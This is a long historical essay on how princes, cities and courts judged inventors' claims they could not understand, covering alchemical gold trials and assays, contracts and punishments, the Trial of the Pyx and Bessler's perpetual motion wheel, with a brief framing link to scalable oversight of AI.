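# How rulers, courts and publics judged inventors' claims they could not understand

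## The problem of checking a claim without understanding it

For centuries, people with money or authority have had to decide whether an invention worked when they could not follow how it was supposed to work. Alchemists approached princes, engineers approached city councils, and later promoters approached governments and the investing public. The claimant, the person who said the invention worked, usually wanted cash, a salary or a privilege. A privilege was an exclusive right that a ruler granted to the inventor or importer of a technique, and the forerunner of the patent. The judge was whoever had to accept or reject the claim, as often a duke as a magistrate. Judges rarely got a full explanation and often could not have followed one.

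Artificial intelligence has produced a modern version of the problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot evaluate unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the aim as reliable supervision of systems that may be more capable than their evaluator. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, who described scalable oversight as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Researchers have since tested several methods in experiments.

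Princes of the early modern Holy Roman Empire wanted to build laboratories and pay for large alchemical operations. Nummedal (2008), in *Contracting the philosopher's stone*, writes that they feared hiring a false alchemist because they had few obvious ways to tell one from a real one. Knowledge of mechanics was also too limited to help much in judging machines. The Public Domain Review's *The Dreams of an Inventor in 1420* observes of an Italian inventor's sketchbook that a person who knew so little about mechanical force could imagine almost any device and believe it practical, and that such a device would occasionally work. A prince who knew no more mechanics than the inventor could not rule out the impossible devices in advance.

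Filippo Brunelleschi, the architect of the dome of Florence cathedral, proposed the usual bargain in a 1421 petition to the city about a cargo boat that he said would haul loads more cheaply. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on the Venetian Statute of 1474*, recounts that he refused to make the machine public for fear that someone else would profit from his skill, but promised to "open up what he is hiding" once he had an exclusive right. Florence gave him that right for three years and ordered that any rival vessel of a new design be burned. According to Foreman, in *The Long Road to Protecting Inventions With Patents*, the boat sank on its first voyage.

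### Three questions that judges ran together

A judge who does not understand an inventor's claim still has to find out whether the effect occurs, whether it occurs for the reason the claimant gives, and whether it will occur at the scale the claimant promises. One demonstration seldom settles all three questions, though judges have often behaved as if it did.

The city of Rhodes misjudged an invention that worked as a model but not at full size. Vitruvius, in *The Ten Books on Architecture*, tells how an architect named Callias brought the city a model of a wall with a revolving crane that could pick up a siege tower and swing it inside. The Rhodians were so impressed that they took away the salary of their own architect, Diognetus, and gave it to Callias. When King Demetrius besieged the city with a tower well over a hundred feet high and weighing 360,000 pounds, Callias admitted that he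 could not lift it.

Vitruvius wrote almost three centuries after the siege and wanted to draw a moral, so his story may be neater than the events, but its mechanics are sound. He observes that an auger can easily bore a hole an inch wide but not one the width of a palm. The modern explanation for the crane is that weight grows with volume, while the strength of a beam or rope grows only with its cross-section. If every dimension is ten times larger, the load increases a thousandfold but the strength only a hundredfold, so a model crane could lift a model tower even if the full-size crane would fail.

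The Rhodians begged Diognetus to come back. He agreed on condition that he could keep the tower if he captured it, had the townspeople pour water and filth in front of the wall overnight, and the tower sank in the mud. His terms required no engineering knowledge of his employers, since he would get the tower only by taking it. (A besieged city still bore the risk that he would fail.)

The question of cause is easier to miss, because a judge who has watched gold come out of a crucible may feel that he has seen enough. When the alchemist Georg Honauer worked for the Duke of Württemberg in the 1590s, an assay could show that the gold was real, but the duke was paying for a way to make more. The wheel that Johann Bessler showed in a German castle in 1721 did turn, but people disputed what turned it. For some purchases the buyer need not care about the cause, since a remedy that cures for a reason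 its seller has misunderstood is still a remedy. But the judge is nearly always paying for future performance, and a demonstration is evidence of that only if the same cause will be at work later.

### When checking is easier than making

A judge can sometimes check a claim without understanding the method behind it, because a result can be far easier to check than to produce. RSA-260, a 260-digit number that is the product of two large primes, is one of the challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published in 1991. The company's encryption system depends on such numbers being hard to factor. Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, as Gudipati (2026) records in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, and broke a record that had stood since February 2020. At first Lu said almost nothing about his method; Scientific American reported a remark, perhaps a joke, about "good old paper and pencil".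 Anyone with a computer could still check his result by dividing the 260-digit number by his 130-digit prime, since a wrong factor would leave a remainder.

That division shows only whether the effect occurred. It doesn't show how Lu found the prime, or therefore whether his method would threaten the longer keys in everyday use. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook went directly from the announcement to asking what it implied for the security of RSA.

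Factoring is also easy to check, because the whole answer fits on a page and success is exactly defined. Most inventions are harder to check. Nobody can watch a wheel for long enough to see that it turns forever. A patient who takes a new medicine may have been about to recover anyway, and a siege crane can be properly tested only in a siege. The judge therefore has to examine a substitute, such as an hour of turning or a wooden model, and needs some reason to believe that the real invention will behave the same way. Finding that reason can take as much expertise as building the invention.

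### Two kinds of error, and why secrecy proved little

False acceptance means accepting a claim that is untrue, as Rhodes did with Callias. False rejection means turning away a claim that is true, as nearly happened with Brunelleschi's plan to build his dome without the rigid timber framework that normally supported such a structure during construction. Kostylo reports that the Florentine masters refused to follow him and kept to the more traditional approach of his rival, Lorenzo Ghiberti, before Brunelleschi won control of the work. Brunelleschi was right about the dome but wrong about the boat, so a judge who relied on his reputation could have been misled.

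General suspicion is not a reliable guide either. The philosopher Leibniz distrusted most of the projectors (the period's word for promoters of schemes) he dealt with. The University of Oxford's *Gottfried Leibniz as a Projector in a World of Projectors* lists among them Hennig Brand, who really had discovered phosphorus.

The harm from each error depends on what the judge grants. A prince who equips a laboratory for a false alchemist loses the money. A city that grants a monopoly on a useless boat loses little directly, though Brunelleschi's terms also kept other people's new boats off the river for three years. False acceptances tend to be discovered when the invention fails, but a false rejection may go unnoticed because nobody builds the invention. A judge who hears only about his false acceptances will probably grow stricter than he should.

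Before inventors had secure rights, secrecy was weak evidence of fraud, because honest people had good reasons to keep quiet. Kostylo relates that in fifteenth-century Venice the glassmaker Angelo Barovier entrusted his recipes for coloured glass to his daughter Marietta. When she left them out, Giorgio Ballarin copied them, passed them to a rival of Barovier's, and went on to become one of the leading glassmakers of Murano. Brunelleschi warned the engineer Mariano Taccola about listeners who "boldly call themselves the inventors of the thing that they first condemned."

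This difficulty arises in any sale of knowledge. In *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property*, Burstein describes what the economist Kenneth Arrow called a "fundamental paradox": the buyer cannot value information until he has it, and once the seller has disclosed it, the buyer can take it without paying. The conventional answer is a legal right that lets the seller disclose it safely. Venice moved towards such a right in 1474 with a general statute protecting new, workable and useful devices for ten years, and its government received well over a thousand petitions between the late fifteenth century and the end of the sixteenth. Kostylo cautions that the statute mostly codified existing custom and that individual petitioners did not appeal to it. For a long time, then, honest inventors also had reason to keep their methods secret, so judges could not tell them from swindlers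 by their silence.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 1 claimant in 20 is genuine. The figure is illustrative, but one real programme endorsed a similar share of inventions. NIST's *Energy Department to Evaluate Promising Energy Technologies*, a 1998 announcement from the US standards agency, reports that the programme evaluated 15,948 energy inventions over 22 years and endorsed 741, slightly under 1 in 20. The match is loose, because endorsement is not the same as truth and most rejected inventions were turned down because they lacked a competitive advantage.

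Now let the judge run a test that genuine claimants pass 90% of the time and frauds pass 30% of the time. ("Frauds" here includes people who are sincerely mistaken.) Bayes' rule gives the chance that a claimant who has passed is genuine, by dividing the genuine passes by all the passes:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.045 / 0.330 ≈ 14%

The number is much lower than most people expect because so few claimants are genuine. Of 2,000 claimants, 100 are genuine, and 30% of the other 1,900 is 570, more than five times the number of genuine claimants.

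| Pass rates | Genuine claimants who pass (of 100) | Frauds who pass (of 1,900) | Chance that a pass is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine 90%, frauds 30% | 90 | 570 | 14% |
| Genuine 100%, frauds 30% | 100 | 570 | 15% |
| Genuine 90%, frauds 1% | 90 | 19 | 83% |
| Genuine 45%, frauds 1% | 45 | 19 | 70% |

When genuine claims are rare, a judge needs above all to reduce the share of frauds who pass the test. Cutting that share to 1% raises the chance that a passing claim is genuine from 14% to 83%, while passing every genuine claimant raises it by only one percentage point. Even a harsh test that rejects 55 of every 100 good inventions makes a pass far more trustworthy than the lenient test does.

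Repeating the lenient test does not help to expose a man with a hidden compartment, because he passes the fourth time for the same reason as the first. After four passes, the judge should still put the chance that the claim is genuine at about 14%. That chance would rise to 81% if each fraud passed by luck, independently each time.

### When a check can be said to have worked

A judge can be right by accident, so a right verdict is not enough to show that a check worked. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2025) offers a better standard, the severity requirement. Data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Callias's model would have worked just as smoothly whether or not anyone could build the full-size crane, so the Rhodians had no evidence on the question of scale. Mayo also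 holds that honestly trying to find the flaw is not enough if the test is weak.

A check worked if it would probably have stopped the claim had it been false and would probably have let it through had it been true. The second condition is needed because a judge who refused every claim would never accept a false one.

Mayo criticizes the Bayesian tests that some statisticians recommend, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In one example she discusses, someone sees a single white swan. The sighting fits "90% of swans are white" far better than "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to establish the 90%, because so many other proportions remain possible. A judge makes the same mistake when he searches a supposedly self-moving wheel for a hidden servant, finds nobody, and concludes that the wheel moves itself, although he has ruled out only one trick. The arithmetic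 in the table holds despite this objection only if the 30% or the 1% covers every way a false claim could pass, including those the judge has not thought of, and that number is very hard to know.

### What the historical record leaves out

Spectacular frauds and inventors who were later proved right left the most records, and both are over-represented in what people remember. Nummedal's *Alchemy and Authority in the Holy Roman Empire* draws on contracts and laboratory inventories, but also on criminal trial records and satires, which were unlikely to mention an alchemist who quietly failed and went home. Princeton University Library's *Philosophers or Frauds?* reports little evidence of deliberate fraud. It describes the false alchemist as a stock literary figure whom alchemists themselves used to set their own work apart. If that is right, many of the untrue claims came from people who believed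 them, and a judge who looked only for signs of lying would have missed those claims.

Ordinary claimants from later periods are not much easier to find. Yamamoto (2015), in *Medicine, metals and empire*, notes that historians know relatively little about eighteenth-century projectors, particularly those outside learned circles, partly for lack of evidence. Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, complains that his fellow historians have concentrated on technologies that worked and neglected those that failed. Historians can therefore use a famous case to learn how a particular check let an error through, but they cannot work out how often it did by counting famous cases.

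The American energy programme is unusual in having counted every request it received, 33,430 in all. It turned away 17,482 without an evaluation, largely for poor documentation, obvious technical flaws or irrelevance to energy, and rejected another 14,239 during evaluation, mostly at the first review. NIST reports that more than 500 endorsed inventions received support and reached the market, with total sales of over $1 billion. NIST gives no figure for how many of the rejected inventions would have worked, and it is hard to see how anyone could have collected one.

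## Alchemists' gold: assays, contracts and punishment

In the sixteenth century, German princes could have a trained assayer measure how much gold a piece of metal contained, and an alchemist could do little to deceive him. Several princes still spent heavily on alchemists who never made any gold. The assay could not show where the metal had come from, so princes tried to protect themselves with contracts and, when those failed, with hangings.

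### Why doctrine could not protect a prince

Duke Friedrich I of Württemberg, who ruled from Stuttgart between 1593 and 1608, could not reject alchemists' claims on the modern ground that gold is a chemical element and no furnace will turn iron into it. Hofacker (2000), in *Alchemie und Alchemisten am Hof Herzog Friedrichs I. von Württemberg*, writes that hardly any of the duke's contemporaries doubted that transmutation, the conversion of one metal into another, was possible in principle. According to a theory that went back to Aristotle, all matter arose from earth, water, air and fire, so changing the mixture ought to produce a different substance. Alchemists added that base metals were unripe or diseased, and that a skilled worker could bring them to maturity as gold. As an example they could point to saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, which forms in the earth of stables and cattle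 pens and looked to them like base matter turning into something noble.

Dym (2010), in *Toward a Social History of Alchemy*, a review of Nummedal's book, notes that contemporaries could not easily tell alchemy from smelting. Lazarus Ercker, one of the most respected metallurgists of the century, promoted a new process at the Dresden court in much the same language as the alchemists competing for patronage. A prince who turned away everyone who offered to improve metals would also have turned away men like Ercker. Friedrich sent for wool specialists from England, coal miners from Liège and silk makers from Italy, and he looked for gold-makers in the same spirit.

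Some of the doubters knew a great deal of chemistry. Count Wolfgang II of Hohenlohe had a laboratory in his castle at Weikersheim and did the experiments himself. Weyer, in *Die chemisch-alchemischen Experimente Graf Wolfgangs II. von Hohenlohe*, quotes a letter of October 1597 in which the count told Friedrich that he had long searched in these matters without finding anything, and for the time being gave the work little credence. Because his doubt rested on his own failures, it gave him no reason to say that another alchemist must fail too.

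### What a fire assay measures

A fire assay uses heat and acid to measure how much gold or silver a sample contains. In *Fire Management in Practice*, Oakley (2025), who built charcoal furnaces to find out how the old ones behaved, divides the assay into two main processes, cupellation and parting.

In cupellation, the assayer weighs the sample and melts it with lead in a cupel, a thick-walled, porous cup. Air oxidizes the molten lead, which soaks into the cup and takes copper and other base metals with it. Gold and silver do not oxidize under these conditions and stay behind as a small bead. The bead's weight as a fraction of the sample's gives the share of gold and silver combined.

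For parting, the assayer puts the bead in nitric acid, which dissolves the silver and leaves the gold. If the bead holds too little silver, the acid cannot get through it, so the assayer first melts in more. If a 1,000-milligram sample leaves a 500-milligram bead, and 120 milligrams remain after the acid, the sample was 12% gold, 38% silver and 50% base metal.

The method could detect very small quantities. In 1588 the Margrave of Brandenburg-Ansbach sent Count Wolfgang three samples of ore from his mines. Weyer explains that the count weighed them by a miniature hundredweight of 3.65 grams, divided into 100 "pounds" of 32 "lot" each, so one lot was just over a milligram. He reported three lot of gold, with some silver in it, in the lead he smelted from one ore. He did not part the gold from the silver, which would have required expensive acid, but judged the proportion of gold by colour.

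An assay also depended on the assayer's skill. When the margrave sent Wolfgang more ore, which his own assayers had already tested, some of Wolfgang's figures differed from theirs. Wolfgang suspected that they had used a different flux, the substance that helps ore melt. Ercker, who served the Habsburg emperors for 29 years and became master of the Prague mint, admitted that control of the fire "cannot be very well described" and came only with practice. A prince who could not assay therefore had to trust someone who could, though he could at least send parts of the same sample to two assayers who did not know of each other.

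But even a perfect assay shows only what the sample is made of. Gold from a mine, a melted ring or a miraculous tincture, if one existed, would leave the same bead.

Assays were decisive when the claim was about a metal's composition. In 1597 Friedrich sent Wolfgang a piece of *luna fixa*, or "fixed silver", which supposedly resisted nitric acid as gold does. The first samples disappointed, so in October the duke sent another and assured the count that this one was genuine and contained no gold. Wolfgang warmed some of it in nitric acid. Most of it dissolved, leaving less than a quarter as a black powder, which turned out to be gold when he heated it. The duke's fixed silver was an ordinary alloy of gold and silver. Wolfgang sent him the gold in a twist of paper and politely left it to people who had seen real *luna fixa* to say whether the sample was genuine.

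### Honauer's iron

Georg Honauer, a young man from Moravia, arrived in Stuttgart in 1596 under the invented title of Lord of Brunhoff and Grobeschütz. The Public Domain Review's *The Gilded Gallows of Georg Honauer (1597)* says he offered to produce 800 ducats' worth of fine gold from every hundred pounds of iron. A friend vouched for him, saying he had seen Honauer draw gold out of a lead bullet at a military camp in Hungary.

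Friedrich asked for a small trial first. Honauer performed it, and the duke's mining adviser assayed the product and found it "at least as good as ducat-quality gold". The duke then had his summerhouse in Stuttgart converted into a laboratory and ordered 200,000 ducats' worth of gold. Honauer replied that he did not have enough chemicals to make that much, and they settled on 36,000 ducats a month, indefinitely. Friedrich had nearly two tons of iron carted more than 150 miles from his armoury at Mömpelgard, now Montbéliard in France. Honauer also asked for other materials, including 1,030 pounds of saltpetre and 1,852 pounds of lead.

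Honauer fled when he saw the scale of the task. Duke Friedrich believed he had watched a real transmutation and wanted Honauer back, so he had the court painter make wanted posters. His men soon caught Honauer and made him try again, and this time he failed. A court convicted him of fraud and of posing as a nobleman. Friedrich had the unconverted iron made into a gilded gallows thirty feet high, and on 2 April 1597 he had Honauer hanged from it in a robe of gold brocade.

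The Public Domain Review does not explain how Honauer passed the small trial. The obvious way was salting, secretly adding the promised product to the materials before or during a test. A pinch of gold dust in the crucible would have been enough, and the mining adviser's finding of real gold would have been correct.

A fraud who salts a trial has to supply the gold himself, so his costs rise with the size of the trial. A trial exposes salting once the gold it requires is worth more than he can hope to collect by passing. At the rate Honauer promised, one pound of iron should yield eight ducats' worth of gold. That was about 14 gulden at the prices Weyer found in the accounts of Wolfgang's court, or eight weeks' wages for a mason earning a quarter of a gulden a day. A swindler could raise that much, and it would be a cheap way into a duke's service. But a ducat contained about 3.5 grams of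 gold, so Honauer would have needed some 125 kilograms to fake a single month's target.

Friedrich paid for the laboratory, the chemicals and the transport too early. He relied on a trial that a fraud could afford to fake, and spent the money before reaching one that would have been too expensive to fake. If his hundredweight was a hundred pounds, he also sent too little iron to meet even one month's target. The 3,618 pounds would have yielded 28,944 ducats at eight ducats a pound.

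His gamble was understandable all the same. At Weyer's prices, the iron, saltpetre and lead cost about 300 gulden in total, while the gold Honauer promised from them was worth around 50,000. A one-in-150 chance of success would have covered the cost of those materials, though not of the laboratory or the other chemicals. A man who accepted transmutation in principle, and had just seen his own official confirm the product, would have put the odds much higher.

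Honauer had also left dissatisfied people in Schaffhausen. *Schreiben an Louis Lwscuyer gen. Edelknecht*, an entry in the Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg, lists a letter of 30 December 1596 from a man there about tricks Honauer had performed for him, and one of March 1597 in which the town asked for help recovering the money of an innkeeper Honauer had cheated. If Honauer had been in Schaffhausen before he came to Stuttgart, the duke might have learned more from a few inquiries there than from the assay.

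A large trial can also lead a ruler to reject a real discovery. An honest inventor whose process worked only in a small crucible would have failed the duke's trial, as Honauer did. A judge who wants to find out whether any transmutation occurs at all does better to keep the trial small and control what goes into it.

### Gold in and gold out

Duke Friedrich bought a nobleman's house at Kirchheim unter Teck around 1600 and set up a laboratory there. Heinrich Nüscheler, the first alchemist to work in it, claimed to turn lead into gold with a universal tincture. According to Kirchheim Palace's *Searching for Gold in Kirchheim*, he had secretly mixed real gold into the tincture. The duke's people soon noticed, and Nüscheler was hanged in Stuttgart.

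An assay of the tincture before the trial would have revealed the gold, but that would not have proved cheating, because many alchemists openly started with some. They hoped to extract the "soul" of gold, the *anima solis*, and transfer it to other metals. Count Wolfgang had worked on nothing else. In 1597 his son wrote from Hungary that he had met a physician who found it easy to extract this soul and colour silver, lead and mercury with it. The physician added that the process made no profit, since it lost 16 ducats in every 1,000. A modern chemist would expect about this loss from dissolving gold and recovering it.

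To test a claim to have made gold, a judge had to assay everything that went into the process and everything that came out, then subtract the first amount of gold from the second. If ten grams went in and ten came out, the process had made no gold, however impressive it looked. The judge did not need a view on the theory of metals, and the test worked even with a very small amount of material.

In 1595 a man named Michael Polhaimer offered to teach Count Wolfgang how to make silver out of mercury. The count wrote down the terms in his own hand, probably straight after they had talked. Two pounds of mercury should yield 24 lot of silver (about 350 grams) "over" the silver added at the start, and ten lot should remain after all costs. The new silver should also pass the assay. Because the terms counted only silver beyond the original amount, they ruled out the simplest trick, which was to pass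 off the added silver as newly made.

He was also careful about the procedure. A second note in the file records two lot of beaten silver, four of nitric acid, eight of mercury and four of water, as well as the weight of the glass flask, 11¼ lot. He then mixed small quantities of an oily ingredient and the acid in several proportions, and marked which mixture was "good". Weighing the ingredients was sensible because the process could easily mislead an observer. Silver disappears from sight when it dissolves in nitric acid, and mercury brings it back out of the clear liquid as bright metal. Anyone who had forgotten the two lot added at the start might have thought new silver was forming.

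None of this protected Count Wolfgang's money. He signed a contract and paid Polhaimer an advance of more than a hundred gulden, and Polhaimer ran off with the money the following night. The count's men caught him within days and locked him in the castle for two years. Wolfgang then made him a clerk in the chancellery, and Polhaimer kept the job until he died in a duel.

A patron could also be cheated when he bought the ingredients himself. An 1879 newspaper anecdote, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes an alchemist named Daniel who spent two years distributing a powder called usufur among the druggists of Florence. He then offered to make gold for Duke Cosimo and invited him to buy all the ingredients. Materials worth about a ducat, including some of the powder, produced gold worth fifty. The story is probably untrue, but the method would work. The powder already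 contained the gold when the duke bought it, so only an assay of the powder would have exposed the fraud, however closely his servants watched Daniel.

### Contracts, supervision and security

Princes relied on more than trials. Nummedal has studied how patrons and alchemists tried to reduce their risks, especially through the contracts they signed. Dym finds these contracts businesslike and similar to agreements for mining and metallurgical projects. Mining investors also had to pay for months of work before they knew whether there was anything in the ground.

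In 1592, before he inherited Württemberg, Friedrich had already signed such a contract with Laurent de Villermin, one of his financial agents, for turning silver into gold. In Stuttgart he added supervision, and in 1595 he wrote the rules for his main laboratory himself. Inspectors, the first of them the theologian Lukas Osiander, had to make sure that the workers did their tasks promptly and did not waste materials or use them for other purposes. Two clerks ran the storeroom and the cash box, from which the staff drew their weekly wages.

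Hofacker distinguishes this laboratory sharply from the scandals. Its workers included highly qualified goldsmiths and physicians, who spent much of their time analysing local ores and looking for sources of saltpetre and sulphur. They were paid weekly for doing the work, so they had no reason to pretend it had succeeded, and they had no large advance to run away with. However, the inspectors were there to stop materials from leaving the laboratory, and a man who smuggled gold in would have broken none of the rules Hofacker describes.

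The men who robbed Friedrich were those he had recruited from outside on the promise of gold. Some took large advances and never arrived, and others failed to return from business trips. One left with silver coins worth 11,000 gulden that he was supposed to turn into gold. He wrote from France to thank the duke for his hospitality, called the money his consulting fee and enclosed a receipt.

These men made their profit entirely from the advance. A patron could have limited his losses by financing only the first small batch and paying for every later one out of the gold already delivered. A real gold-maker would hardly have minded, since the gold from each batch should have been worth many times the cost of the next. Governments later applied the same idea by offering inventors money for a measured result.

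A ruler could also take security. Friedrich had backed the alchemist and merchant Nikolaus Wasserhuhn. When Wasserhuhn could not repay a loan, he offered the duke alchemical recipes in settlement. Archivportal-D's *Herzog Friedrich von Württemberg bürgt für den Alchemisten und Kaufmann Nikolaus Wasserhuhn* records that three men, including an Osiander, wrote opinions on the recipes. The duke's side had Wasserhuhn arrested and released him only after he had handed over his son as a pledge. Such a pledge gives a debtor a strong reason not to flee, but it has no effect on whether his recipes work.

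A contract could also record what the claimant did not promise. An undated draft agreement between Count Wolfgang and the physician Andreas Orthelius requires Orthelius to reveal every manual skill he had in making medicines. It excludes transmutation on the grounds that the subject was above his understanding and outside his experience. The exclusion gave the count some evidence of Orthelius's honesty, since a swindler would have had little reason to disclaim the most lucrative part of the trade. Years later, Wolfgang took him on as his laboratory assistant.

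Alexander Stocker, who followed Nüscheler at Kirchheim, also failed in his experiments, but he escaped a death sentence by pointing out that his contract with the duke gave no assurance of success. This protection was fair to an honest experimenter, but a fraud could have asked for the same clause, and Stocker's failure does not show which he was.

### What the trials established

Duke Friedrich had five of his unsuccessful gold-makers condemned to death for theft, fraud and embezzlement, in proceedings that Hofacker considers legally very dubious. Hofacker writes that the scandals at Stuttgart were unremarkable for the time and that only the duke's reaction was unusual. He attributes that reaction to Friedrich's deep belief in what alchemy could do.

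That conviction made failure look like guilt, because if transmutation was possible and an alchemist had sworn he could do it, his failure suggested that he had lied. If transmutation is impossible, he may simply have been wrong about chemistry, like the rest of his profession. Nummedal argues, in Dym's summary, that people at the time did distinguish fraud from legitimate alchemy, and she found about eleven fraud cases in four principalities between 1575 and 1606. But they seem to have drawn the line between true and false alchemists, which left little room for one who was sincere but mistaken. According to the Public Domain Review, people applied the German word *Betrüger* (cheat) to unsuccessful alchemists whether or not they had set out to deceive.

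Where courts lacked other evidence, they relied on confessions. Hans Heinrich von Mühlenfels, the third alchemist at Kirchheim, worked there for two years without satisfying Duke Friedrich and then admitted fraud under torture. Hofacker gives reasons to doubt the confession. Michael Sendivogius, a Polish nobleman and one of the most admired alchemists in Europe, had come to Württemberg to work for Friedrich. Within weeks he was seized while visiting Mühlenfels at a castle and thrown into a dungeon. He escaped and complained to the emperor and the king of Poland, and the duke's government needed a culprit quickly. Mühlenfels confessed to all the usual alchemical swindles and to having arranged the arrest to get rid of a rival. Yet the files show that Friedrich himself had sent Mühlenfels to Prague to recruit Sendivogius, and that Mühlenfels had helped Sendivogius escape.

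Hans Heinrich Mühlenfels's interrogation lasted from 18 to 27 June 1606, and the judges sentenced him on 30 June (Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg, *Verhörprotokoll Hans Heinrich Mühlenfels'. Konzept und Reinschrift* and *Peinliches Urteil wider Hans Heinrich Müller genannt Mühlenfels. Kopie*). An innocent man might well have confessed in those ten days too, so by Mayo's standard of a severe test, the confession was poor evidence that he had cheated anyone.

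The best-known trial took place a generation earlier at Wolfenbüttel, the residence of Duke Julius of Braunschweig. Anna Zieglerin, her husband, the jester Heinrich Schombach, and Philipp Sömmering, a former schoolmaster and pastor, had won the duke's confidence. Niedersächsische Bibliographie's *Ziegler, Anne Marie von* records that Zieglerin and her husband promised him a tincture that would draw gold from other metals and prolong life. Combined Academic Publishers' *Anna Zieglerin and the Lion's Blood*, an account of Nummedal's book about her, adds that the group offered spiritual salvation as well as profit. Julius could have assayed the gold, but he could not tell within a few years whether he would live longer, and he could never check his salvation, so even an impatient patron could always find a reason to wait. The group kept its position for about three years.

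Zieglerin and Schombach tried to flee in 1574, but the duke's men caught them. They confessed under torture, and Zieglerin and Sömmering both died on 7 February 1575. The case is weak evidence of how a court judged an alchemical claim, because the charges went far beyond alchemy. Niedersächsische Bibliographie mentions several frauds and the murders of people who knew about them, and a court that believed the murders had happened did not need to decide whether anyone could make the tincture.

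### Whom a penalty deters

Harsh punishment might still have been worthwhile if it had kept frauds away. Whether it does depends on what each kind of claimant expects to happen to him, and some invented figures help to show this. Suppose that a prince pays an advance of 100 gulden and promises 500 more for success. A fraud takes the advance and runs. If his chance of being caught is *q*, and if capture costs him the advance and a penalty that he would pay *P* gulden to avoid, his expected gain is

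(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × *P*

An honest alchemist spends the advance on materials and stays to the end. If he thinks that his chance of success is *s*, and if the prince punishes every failure, he expects

*s* × 500 − (1 − *s*) × *P*

The table assumes that the prince catches 30% of frauds, that a realistic inventor with a promising process thinks he has a 60% chance of success, and that a self-deceived alchemist thinks he has a 98% chance when his actual chance is zero.

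| Claimant | No penalty | Penalty worth 300 gulden | Penalty worth 5,000 gulden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud who means to run | +70 | −20 | −1,430 |
| Realistic inventor | +300 | +180 | −1,700 |
| Self-deceived alchemist | +490 | +484 | +390 |

With no penalty, everyone applies. The moderate penalty is enough to deter this fraud, and the realistic inventor still applies. The severe penalty deters the inventor too, but not the self-deceived alchemist, because he doesn't expect to fail.

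The severe penalty does help when frauds usually escape. The moderate penalty deters a fraud only if he thinks he has more than a 25% chance of being caught, while the severe one deters him above about 2%. This was an advantage in an empire of many small territories, where a man with a fast horse could be under another prince's protection within days. But under the severe penalty, an honest claimant will apply only if he is at least 91% sure of success. Few careful people are that sure of an untried process, so the prince is left with applicants who are either right or deluded, and he cannot tell which from their confidence.

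If deliberate fraud was as rare as Princeton University Library suggests, alchemists who sincerely believed their own false claims were the larger problem. A prince could have spared the realistic inventor by punishing only proven deceit, such as hiding gold in a tincture, but he would have needed a court that could distinguish deceit from honest failure without torture.

The deterrent effect in Württemberg is hard to measure because nobody counted the people who stayed away. It did not deter everyone, since Nüscheler, Stocker and Mühlenfels all came to work for Friedrich after Honauer had died on a gilded gallows. Friedrich did lose good contacts after the arrest of Sendivogius. His relations with the alchemists of Prague broke off, work stopped in two of his laboratories, and he knew that his name was ruined among alchemists. In October 1605 he warned his son, who was visiting Prague, that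 the alchemists there promised much and led the unwary astray, and said he had learned this more thoroughly than any other prince in the Empire.

### The Trial of the Pyx

The English government used the same assay much more successfully to check its own coins. In the Trial of the Pyx, which dates from the Middle Ages, Royal Mint officials set aside a few coins from each batch in a locked chest, the pyx. A jury of London goldsmiths later weighed and assayed a selection of them against a standard. This tested the claim of the master of the mint, who had agreed to strike coins of a certain weight and fineness.

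A mint master promised coins of a set composition, which a fire assay could measure, so nobody needed to ask where the gold had come from. He also gained nothing by salting, because secretly adding enough gold to meet the standard fulfilled his promise.

The jurors did not have to melt the whole coinage either. If one coin in ten is bad, the chance that fifty coins chosen at random include no bad one is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about half of 1%. A master who debased only a handful of coins would probably escape, but he would make very little money. Detecting a small shortfall in every coin takes more care. Random errors largely cancel out when many coins are weighed together, so the average of a hundred coins varies only about a tenth as much as a single coin. A jury that allowed the average the same tolerance as a single coin, say 1%, would let a master make every coin 0.8% too light and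 keep the difference.

The examiners were more independent than a prince's household staff, but not fully independent. Kilburn-Toppin (2019), in *A place of great trust to be supplied by men of skill*, describes the assayers at Goldsmiths' Hall and the Mint, whose results affected the reputations and livelihoods of London's goldsmiths and merchants. The two workshops sometimes shared assayers. Richard Rogers was assay master of the Goldsmiths' Company from 1559 to 1567 and also became assay master at the Mint in 1566.

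Still, Friedrich's mining adviser had also been independent of Honauer, and had assayed the gold correctly. The more important difference was who supplied the sample. Honauer produced his own from a crucible he had charged himself, whereas the coins for the pyx were supposed to come from the Mint's ordinary output. A master who could choose which coins went into the chest would have passed every trial, however skilled and honest the jury.

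## Demonstrations under guard: perpetual motion machines

A perpetual motion machine would keep moving forever, and perhaps do useful work, without fuel, wind, water or winding. A judge has nothing to assay, so he can only watch the machine run and try to make sure that nothing else is driving it. He has to look for side channels, which are hidden routes by which power, material or the right answer reaches a device or a claimant during a test. If Honauer slipped gold into his crucible, he used a side channel. In 1717 a German prince took more trouble than most to cut a wheel off from outside help, but he seems to have missed the most important side channel.

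### The covered wheel

Johann Bessler, a Saxon clockmaker and healer who called himself Orffyreus, exhibited a series of wheels in Germany from 1712. Jenkins (2013) explains in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* that Bessler credited their motion to gravity alone. Weights inside each wheel supposedly shifted as it turned, so it could never balance. Bessler kept the mechanism covered and refused to reveal it until someone paid him. At one point he demanded £20,000, as much as the British Parliament had offered for a way to find longitude at sea.

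Gould (1928), in *The Wheel of Orffyreus 1*, describes early demonstrations in which Orffyreus's wheels lifted a weight on a rope wound round the axle, apparently for no more than a minute or so. Gould, an English naval officer, thought the wheel might be genuine, but even he suspected that momentum did much of the lifting.

Critics soon suggested a hidden drive, and in October 1715 Bessler submitted his third wheel to a commission at Merseburg. *Official Examinations*, a web page that draws on a modern book about the wheel, gives a translation of the resulting certificate. Bessler lifted the wheel off its posts, the commissioners inspected the posts and bearings, and he set the wheel going again on a different support with the ends of the axle exposed. The commissioners also searched the rooms above, below and on either side before the trial began, but the certificate doesn't mention anyone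 staying in those rooms while the wheel ran.

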